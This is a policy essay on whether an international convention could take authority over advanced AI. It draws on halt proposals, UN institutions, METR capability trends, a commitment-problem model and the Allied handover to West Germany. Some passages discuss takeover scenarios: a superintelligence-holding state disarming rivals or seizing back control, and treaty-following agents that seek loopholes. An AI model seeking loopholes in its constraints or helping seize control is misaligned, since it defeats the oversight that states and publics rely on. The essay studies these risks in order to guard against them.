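MIRI's proposal measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Companies had already released some models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by 2025. MacAskill's project would require approval only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, and would then carry out much larger runs itself.

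Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced Nvidia chips outside monitored sites. They would also ban research into better training methods. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed limit would steadily weaken without this ban. Countries that refused to comply would face sanctions, and possibly stronger measures.

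The MIRI group acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist and proposes working toward it in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits of a halt when alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend) has a long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored project is ready to proceed. They do not require public consent. Two governments could therefore decide for everyone when to resume, which is when a founding convention would matter most.

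The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. An opinion poll, a set of national referendums and a global assembly could easily differ on whether the public agreed, and a government that wanted to resume development would choose the result that suited it.

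### A framework treaty with protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes the method used for the UN's climate treaty. States would first sign a general treaty on objectives and principles, then negotiate separate protocols on particular problems, with safety first. The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Governments could treat systems on the lowest level as they liked and would license those on the second. Only an international joint laboratory could develop systems on the third level, and nobody could develop those on the fourth until they became safer.

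The approach lets governments agree on easy matters without waiting for hard ones. Cass-Beggs and colleagues also want states to promise early to share the wealth from AI, since promises are easier to make before anyone has the money. But the general treaty would work through a Conference of the Parties, the same kind of body that failed to reach a general agreement on climate change in November 2026. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that a "legitimate and globally representative process" should make all decisions about global risks, but they have not yet designed one.

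| Proposal | Convener | Who decides | Who would hold power over AI | Role of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month convention | United States, after an expert panel's declaration | Mainly the United States | Depends on the treaties | None specified |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States and a few democracies | Member governments, by weighted vote | The joint project | Only through governments |
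| Agreement to halt superintelligence | United States and China | Executive Council that starts with those two | Coalition authorities that monitor chips and training | Only through governments |
| Framework treaty | States, in official negotiations | Conference of the Parties, then a council for safety | An agency and a joint laboratory | A representative process, not yet designed |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody named | Nobody named | Nobody named | Consent before the ban ends |

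### What the United Nations has set up

The UN's new institutions can inform governments and bring them together. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). It released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The panel warned that by the time evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). In the autumn it published its first report on a single subject, AI agents, and urged governments to add safeguards without waiting for a full scientific explanation (TecnoAndroid, *Agenti AI, il panel ONU chiede regole subito ai governi*). The panel cannot require governments to follow its advice, and the Dialogue, whose new co-chairs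 are preparing a second meeting, is a forum for discussion.

In Goldberg's *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, says that 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches in September 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier. The UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Its purpose was not to negotiate rules, but António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used it to ask states to set up a framework with independent oversight by the following year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

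Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have gone further, proposing compulsory risk assessments before a model's release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* criticises the Security Council for not considering these proposals when it met on AI in September. Such an agency would come closest to the authority over advanced AI that the think tanks describe, but it would need the agreement of the states where the leading developers work.

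### Washington and Beijing

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed on 29 September, is one page long and voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of checks, including the companies' own controls, an internal team to test them and an outside auditor. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but neither date is legally binding.

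The government may add some compulsory rules. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by the intelligence director Jay Clayton, is due to report around the beginning of February. Clayton says the group is considering whether developers should have to report incidents, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

The United States and China agreed in September to start a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and to set up a channel for urgent warnings about incidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military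 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Neither agreement provides for inspections.

On the same day, Trump told the other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued a binding rule restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad, which China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

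## Whether a founding convention could be given authority over advanced AI

President Trump's opposition to "globalist" rules makes it unlikely that the United States will soon call a world convention on AI, and his understandings with China are limited. No written statement after the November talks recorded the understanding on military decisions, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the two countries' dialogue as a way to reduce suspicion, not a form of arms control.

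The idea is easier to judge if we assume that the holder, meaning the government or coalition that controls the most capable AI or enforces a halt, wants to hand over its authority, perhaps because it doubts that its successors would use the power well. A convention that couldn't receive authority from a willing holder would be unlikely to get it from a reluctant one.

The holder would still need a reason to prefer a convention. The United Nations already exists, but any of five governments could veto action there. Publishing the model weights, an option that Forethought mentions, is a transfer nobody can reverse, yet afterwards nobody could forbid anything either. A body made for the purpose might avoid both faults. The case for a convention then depends on five claims:

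1. Somebody can call it in a way that other countries accept.
2. Its members can speak for the people whom its decisions will bind.
3. It can finish before AI progress overtakes its work.
4. It, or a body it creates, can hold what the holder gives it.
5. The holder cannot take the authority back.

The argument fails if any one of them is false.

### Calling the convention

Anyone who controlled advanced AI could easily call a convention if they were willing. Kings, occupying armies and failing congresses have all done it, and even private world federalists managed to hold the meetings. The federalists had no power to give their delegates, but someone who controlled advanced AI would.

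The more serious worry is that other countries would regard the delegates as puppets of whoever holds the AI. The sponsors of the 1945 San Francisco conference chose the guests, wrote the draft, and got nearly the UN Charter they wanted. Elster's finding that conveners usually lose control offers some reassurance, but the conveners he studied were weak or needed the members' goodwill. A holder of advanced AI looks more like the San Francisco sponsors, who could manage without an agreement.

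The holder could answer the suspicion that it secretly means to keep the power by letting others decide how delegates get their seats, for example through a formula agreed with its main rival. A government with that intention would be unlikely to take the risk, so the offer would be good evidence of sincerity. If the holder makes this concession, the claim that somebody can call an acceptable convention seems sound.

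### Speaking for the people it binds

No convention could represent eight billion people the way a parliament represents its voters. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. That independence would protect the members from pressure, but it would also mean that no government had promised to carry out their decisions.

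Niebuhr's objection applies here too. People accept being outvoted when they feel they belong to the same community as the majority, and a government in Beijing or Washington is unlikely to close a data centre because a bare majority of strangers voted for it. McKeon replied that rivals can obey a narrow rule for different reasons. The research on national constitutions also found that agreement among the main rivals helped more than wide participation.

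On that view, a convention speaks well enough for a narrow purpose if the states able to resist it have agreed to be bound and everyone else has a real way to challenge its decisions. This is a weaker claim than saying it speaks for humanity. Such a convention might be obeyed, but a country such as Nigeria or Indonesia would live under terms that stronger states had settled first. That should disappoint supporters who want a convention because it would be democratic.

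### How long conventions take

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long people take to do the same task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months, which is an eightfold increase per year.

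The table applies that rate to earlier conventions, as if each had met during today's AI progress.

| Convention | First meeting | Text in force | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | April 1945 | October 1945 | 6 | 3 times |
| Denmark | October 1848 | June 1849 | 7 | 4 times |
| Bonn | September 1948 | May 1949 | 9 | 5 times |
| Philadelphia | May 1787 | June 1788 | 13 | 9 times |
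| South Africa | May 1994 | February 1997 | 32 | 250 times |
| India | December 1946 | January 1950 | 37 | 650 times |
| Rome | June 1998 | July 2002 | 48 | 4,000 times |
| Law of the Sea | December 1973 | November 1994 | 251 | No sensible figure |

An AI system that could do one day's work when the delegates first met would be able to do about a year's work by the time a constitution written on South Africa's timetable took effect. Conventions can take even longer when they face no pressure to finish. Elster notes that Sweden's 1974 constitution took two parliamentary commissions and almost two decades.

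The assemblies in Denmark and Bonn finished quickly partly because they had few parties to satisfy at the end. Denmark's had one king, and Bonn's had mainly three governments that wanted a result. The UN Charter took even less time, although it needed many more ratifications, because the great powers had spent years planning and brought a draft. The slowest text in the table, on the law of the sea, was meant to settle every use of the oceans at once.

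The growth figures are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% however he varied the analysis, which puts the yearly factor between about 6.5 and 10. The task lengths were much less certain, and in one of his tests could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these abilities are becoming harder for METR to measure.

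People also disagree about how well the chart reflects real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that the length of real research tasks AI can handle is growing far more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. METR, however, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. By October, most of the acceleration came from AI itself (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026)).

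If Naam is right that the real doubling time is eight months, task length would grow about threefold in a year and 64-fold, rather than 4,000-fold, in the four years that Rome needed. A convention as quick as Bonn's could probably cope with that pace. One as long as South Africa's would still see a sixteenfold increase, and its delegates would be writing rules for systems quite unlike those they had first discussed.

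MacAskill hopes that drafting in advance and help from AI systems will make up for the shortage of time. He calls writing proper regulation now the most compelling alternative to his plan, but he prefers to wait, partly because regulators acting now would not have AI help.

AI might speed up its own development more than it speeds up the work of delegates trying to control it. It has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and deciding how a world authority should work is much more like judging a philosophical argument. In METR's latest results, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's researchers also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. This could change as the models improve.

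### What a convention could hold

Authority over advanced AI depends on control of chips, data centres and model weights, and on the few thousand people who know how to use them. A convention has no guards, engineers or income. If a state kept the weights in its own buildings and its own citizens ran them, the convention would have formal authority but no practical control.

The International Criminal Court has a milder form of this problem, because it relies on its member states to make arrests and on banks that may stop serving it because of American sanctions. A body that depended on the holder's own engineers and electricity supply would be even easier to disable.

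The best reply is to divide physical control, as MacAskill's joint project would by splitting the encrypted weights, so that nobody could run the system alone. This is a serious improvement, but it protects only existing systems. The engineers who trained one system can train another if they have chips, so the new body would also need to control the chips. The Baruch talks faced the same problem, because nobody can take back knowledge once people have it.

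The body would also need to control advanced AI safely, which experienced companies find hard. Autonomous AI agents carried out several serious hacking incidents in 2026, although their developers had far more expertise than a new international body would have in its first months. A convention therefore could not safely hold authority over advanced AI on the day it opened. A permanent agency designed by the convention might learn to, if the current holder of that authority lent it staff for a time.

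### The commitment problem

Elster mentions an episode from the end of Czechoslovakia that illustrates why a sincere promise of a handover may not be enough. Abolishing the federation meant that Czech members of the federal parliament would lose their seats. The Czech constitution of 1992 created a senate, which people widely saw as an inducement for those members to vote for abolition. Once they had done so, the politicians in the Czech parliament no longer needed their votes. Three years later, nobody had scheduled elections to the senate.

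The payment was due after the other side had delivered. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they use it to explain some wars. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack early, because the rival can't convincingly promise not to use its strength later.

A handover of AI has the same structure. Other countries can rely on it only while the holder would lose more than it would gain by taking the authority back. The holder would gain whatever it could do with sole control of the best AI. The deterrents include sanctions, the risk of war, and resistance from the holder's own soldiers, officials and workers.

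Both sides of this comparison change as the holder's AI improves. Forethought thinks a project with superintelligence might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly and disarm other powers without bloodshed, though it calls this speculative. Each of those abilities would remove a constraint on the holder. A holder with an automated economy would have less to fear from a strike or an embargo, and one with an automated army wouldn't have to worry, as Louis XVI did in 1789, that its troops would refuse orders.

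As an invented example, suppose that at the handover the holder would gain 10 points and lose 100 by taking the authority back. Also suppose that AI progress doubles the gain and halves the loss each year.

| Months after the handover | Gain from taking it back | Cost of taking it back | Cost divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 6 | 14 | 71 | 5 |
| 12 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 28 | 35 | 1.25 |
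| 24 | 40 | 25 | 0.6 |

The promise stops being credible after about 20 months. In general, if the ratio of cost to gain starts at $R$ and halves every $h$ months, the promise lasts for

$$T = h\,\log_2 R$$

months. In the example, $R$ is 10 and $h$ is 6, so $T$ is 6 × 3.3, or about 20.

Under this formula, slowing the change in power prolongs the promise much more than threatening the holder with heavier penalties, provided that the ratio starts above one. If other countries made the penalties ten times as heavy, $R$ would rise to 100, but the promise would last only 40 months instead of 20. If progress slowed so that the ratio halved every five years, the promise would last more than sixteen years even with the original penalties.

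Other countries would expect the holder to take the authority back after 20 months, so they would have little reason to give up their own means of pressure in the first month. A convention that finished in nine months would not solve the problem either, because it would still have to create something that stopped the holder's advantage from growing afterwards.

A holder that sincerely wants to hand over control could still change its mind. Governments lose elections, and their successors may not share their doubts about power. The United States reversed its position on the International Criminal Court after a change of administration. The same government might also regret its choice if the new authority began to favour a rival.

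### MacAskill's objection and his replies

MacAskill raises a version of this objection to his own proposal for a one-month convention, published by Forethought. The objection is that the delegates' agreements could not be enforced, because the United States would soon afterwards have all the power anyway. He replies that the United States might choose to keep its word even if nobody could force it to. He adds that the delegates could negotiate guarantees that the agreements would stay enforceable, such as a rule that any further AI development must go through an international collaboration.

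The first reply is partly right, since governments often keep promises they could safely break. But it would require other countries to trust every future American government, and they would be making that decision while they still had some bargaining power.

The second reply is better because it changes who controls the improvement. If the joint project owns the most capable systems and no member can run them alone, one member's advantage over the others does not keep growing. But the collaboration would have to be working, with chips and weights under shared control, before the American lead became decisive. If the thirty-day convention only promised to create the collaboration later, that promise would be subject to the commitment problem too.

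MacAskill also discusses keeping any country from getting far ahead, for instance by spreading the AI supply chain across many countries. He finds this interesting and compatible with a convention. It may be the most useful of these ideas for a convention, because a holder that needs machines or chips from abroad has much to lose by breaking its word. The protection lasts only until the holder can make everything itself, which advanced AI might help it do.

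LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* considers a different guarantee, in which states build AI agents to follow their treaties. Such an agent would refuse a government's order to help seize back control. LawAI notes that agents might look for loopholes in the treaty. A simpler problem is that whoever has the weights can retrain the system to obey them. Treaty-following AI could strengthen shared custody but probably couldn't replace it.

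### A halt already in force

A halt changes most of these calculations. If the holder is a coalition that has stopped frontier development, its advantage over other countries grows slowly or not at all, and the convention has time. If secret or permitted research continued progress at a tenth of the present rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about every 40 months. Over a convention as slow as South Africa's, it would grow by about 1.7 times instead of 250.

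A government that broke a halt would also gain little at first, because it would need months to train a better system. If inspectors were monitoring its chips, other governments could respond before that system was ready. By contrast, a holder that already has superintelligence could take its authority back within hours. If the holder is a coalition, each member can resist the others, but this safeguard fails if they all agree to take the power back together.

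The halt has to begin before any one country can dominate the others. It freezes the leading country's advantage without removing it, so a later halt would leave that country's promises worthless. Some development may also continue despite the halt. Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they say that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a voluntary slowdown this year, and several rival companies supported him, but President Trump and the head of the chip maker Nvidia did not.

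Pausing the danger would also remove the pressure that usually makes delegates agree. Taking two decades, as Sweden did, would be tolerable under a perfect halt, but no halt is likely to stay perfect that long. Coalition members who enjoyed deciding for everyone might be in no hurry for the convention to finish, so their sole right to decide when to end the halt would need an expiry date.

### How the Allies gave West Germany its powers back

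The Allies in West Germany transferred authority in stages, and their example is the best there is of a holder that began with nearly total control and ended with none. They approved the Basic Law on 12 May 1949 and issued a second document the same day. CVCE's *Text of the Occupation Statute of Germany (Bonn, 12 May 1949)* (1949) reproduces it from the Allies' official gazette. The Statute gave the new federal government and the states full legislative, executive and judicial powers, subject to these limits:

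- The Allies kept named subjects for themselves. The list began with disarmament, including related scientific research, and went on to foreign affairs, foreign trade, the industrial region of the Ruhr, and the safety of their own troops.
- The Germans could pass laws on those subjects after notifying the Allies, unless the Allies objected.
- Other laws took effect 21 days after the Allies received them if the Allies had not disapproved. Amendments to the Basic Law needed express approval.
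- The Allies could resume full authority if they thought it essential to security, to democratic government in Germany or to their international obligations. They had to tell the Germans first and give their reasons.
- The Allies promised to review the Statute after 12 months, and within 18 months at the latest, in order to extend German powers.

The Statute took effect on 21 September 1949, so the deadline for the review was 21 March 1951. The first revision took effect on 7 March, two weeks early. Governments often put off promised reviews, as they have with the UN Charter, but the Allies had something to gain from keeping this promise. British governments wanted to stop paying for an occupation, and after the Korean War began the Allies also wanted German soldiers.

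The Office of the Historian's *First Instrument of Revision of the Occupation Statute for Germany*, a text in the US State Department's records, shows how the Allies loosened their control. They dropped one reserved subject, supervision of how the Germans used foreign aid, and narrowed others. They also let German laws take effect at once, keeping only the power to annul them afterwards. In return, the West German government accepted liability for Germany's prewar foreign debts, and the Allies issued the revision once the two sides had agreed on the wording (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*).

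| In force | What changed | What the Allies still kept |
|---|---|---|
| September 1949 | West Germany governs itself outside the reserved subjects | Reserved subjects, approval of laws, the right to resume full authority |
| March 1951 | Laws no longer wait for Allied review | Power to annul laws, approval of amendments to the Basic Law |
| May 1955 | The Occupation Statute ends and West Germany joins NATO | Rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole, some emergency powers to protect their troops |
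| June 1968 | The Allies let the emergency powers lapse because German laws now protect their troops | Rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole |
| March 1991 | The treaty on German unity takes effect | None of these rights |

The agreement behind the third step, signed in 1952, gave West Germany full authority over its affairs, with listed exceptions (CVCE, 2003). It was delayed three years because France would not ratify a linked treaty on a European army. The last step also required the Soviet Union's agreement. The treaty on unity ended the rights of all four wartime powers (text in the peace-agreement database PA-X) and entered into force on 15 March 1991 (Deutschlandmuseum, *Germany is sovereign once more*, 1991). The transfer took more than forty-one years.

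The Allies never used their right to resume full authority in West Germany, and the commitment problem explains why. Each year the country became richer and more useful as an ally, and from 1955 it had an army. Taking power back would therefore have done the Allies more harm and less good as time passed. A holder of advanced AI would face the opposite trend unless a halt or shared control stopped its advantage from growing.

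The Allies also gave up ordinary government first and kept control of dangerous matters for longer. They kept their own armies and nuclear weapons throughout, whereas a holder of advanced AI would have to give up the dangerous technology itself.

Still, several of the Statute's devices could be reused. A staged handover of AI might look like this:

1. The holder opens its records, chips and training plans to the new authority's inspectors but keeps control.
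2. The holder announces each large training run in advance, and the authority has 21 days to forbid it.
3. No run can start without the authority's approval, and several states hold parts of the encrypted weights.
4. The holder's remaining powers, including any right to resume control, expire.

A right to resume control would be the hardest part to negotiate. The holder would want one in case the new authority turned out corrupt or incompetent, and might never agree to start without it. To everyone else, it would be a legal excuse for taking the power back. The Statute required the Allies to give advance notice and written reasons, but they could still make the decision alone. A better rule would also require the consent of a state that had been the holder's rival. Each stage should also leave the holder less able to reverse the process, so shared custody of weights and chips has to come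 before the last legal powers expire.

### Holding authority, writing rules and approving a design

Of the three jobs proposed for a convention, holding authority is the least credible, because it would turn a temporary body into a permanent government. It would be thinkable only if a halt were in force, so that the convention only had to keep existing limits in place, and if physical control were divided among states that distrust one another. But states that could arrange this could instead set up a permanent agency with courts and removable officers. A convention should hold authority for a few months at most, while the agency opens.

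A convention that wrote the rules could be credible, but probably only during a halt. Nine months is about the shortest time in which a working body has drafted a constitution for a modern state under outside supervision and seen it take effect, and the world is a harder case than West Germany. Two to three years seems more realistic for a narrow text. Besides the halt, this job has these conditions:

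- The holder does not choose the delegates and, as in South Africa, no bloc has enough of them to pass a text alone.
- The text covers AI only, because every extra subject adds bargains and years.
- The United States and China both have to accept the result, along with any other state that could build advanced AI in secret.
- The authority starts receiving powers in stages before the delegates finish, beginning with inspection, so that the holder gives up something while others can still check it.

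Without a halt to AI development, a convention would probably still be drafting when the systems it meant to govern were built. Its text might still be worth having, but by the time it took effect, whoever controlled those systems might have no reason to obey it.

Approving or rejecting a design is the most credible of the three jobs. Experts and governments could prepare the text over several years, and the convention could hear evidence and vote within about three months. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by about 1.7 times in that period, compared with 250 times on South Africa's timetable. Even this job would be safer with AI development paused, but it might work without a full halt if the pause covered the convention and the first stages of transfer.

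How the members vote on a design depends on what happens if they reject it. Suppose the design is worth 40 points to them out of 100. If rejection leaves everything with the holder, which is worth nothing to the members, they will accept the design. If rejection sends the design back while the halt continues, with a 60% chance of a new one worth 70, rejecting is worth 42 on average. The members would then be right to refuse, and drafters who knew this would have a reason to offer something better from the start. The power to reject means little unless the holder has agreed to the second rule beforehand.

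The convention's vote must also have an agreed legal effect, which South Africa's assembly had and Iceland's council lacked. An American president who wanted to transfer authority over advanced AI could face the same problem as Iceland's council, because 34 senators could block the treaty after the convention had approved it. To prevent this, the Senate would have to consent, before the convention met, to a treaty under which the convention's approval started the transfer.

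Representation is easier to arrange for a vote than for drafting, since members do not have to write anything together. A deal could require approval from both governments and members chosen by lot. The members could refuse a deal that suited only the strongest states, and the governments' approval would commit the states that have to carry it out. The members would need protection from bribes and threats. China and other authoritarian states might refuse to let citizens take part freely, and the convention would then have to meet without those citizens or accept members whom their governments had vetted.
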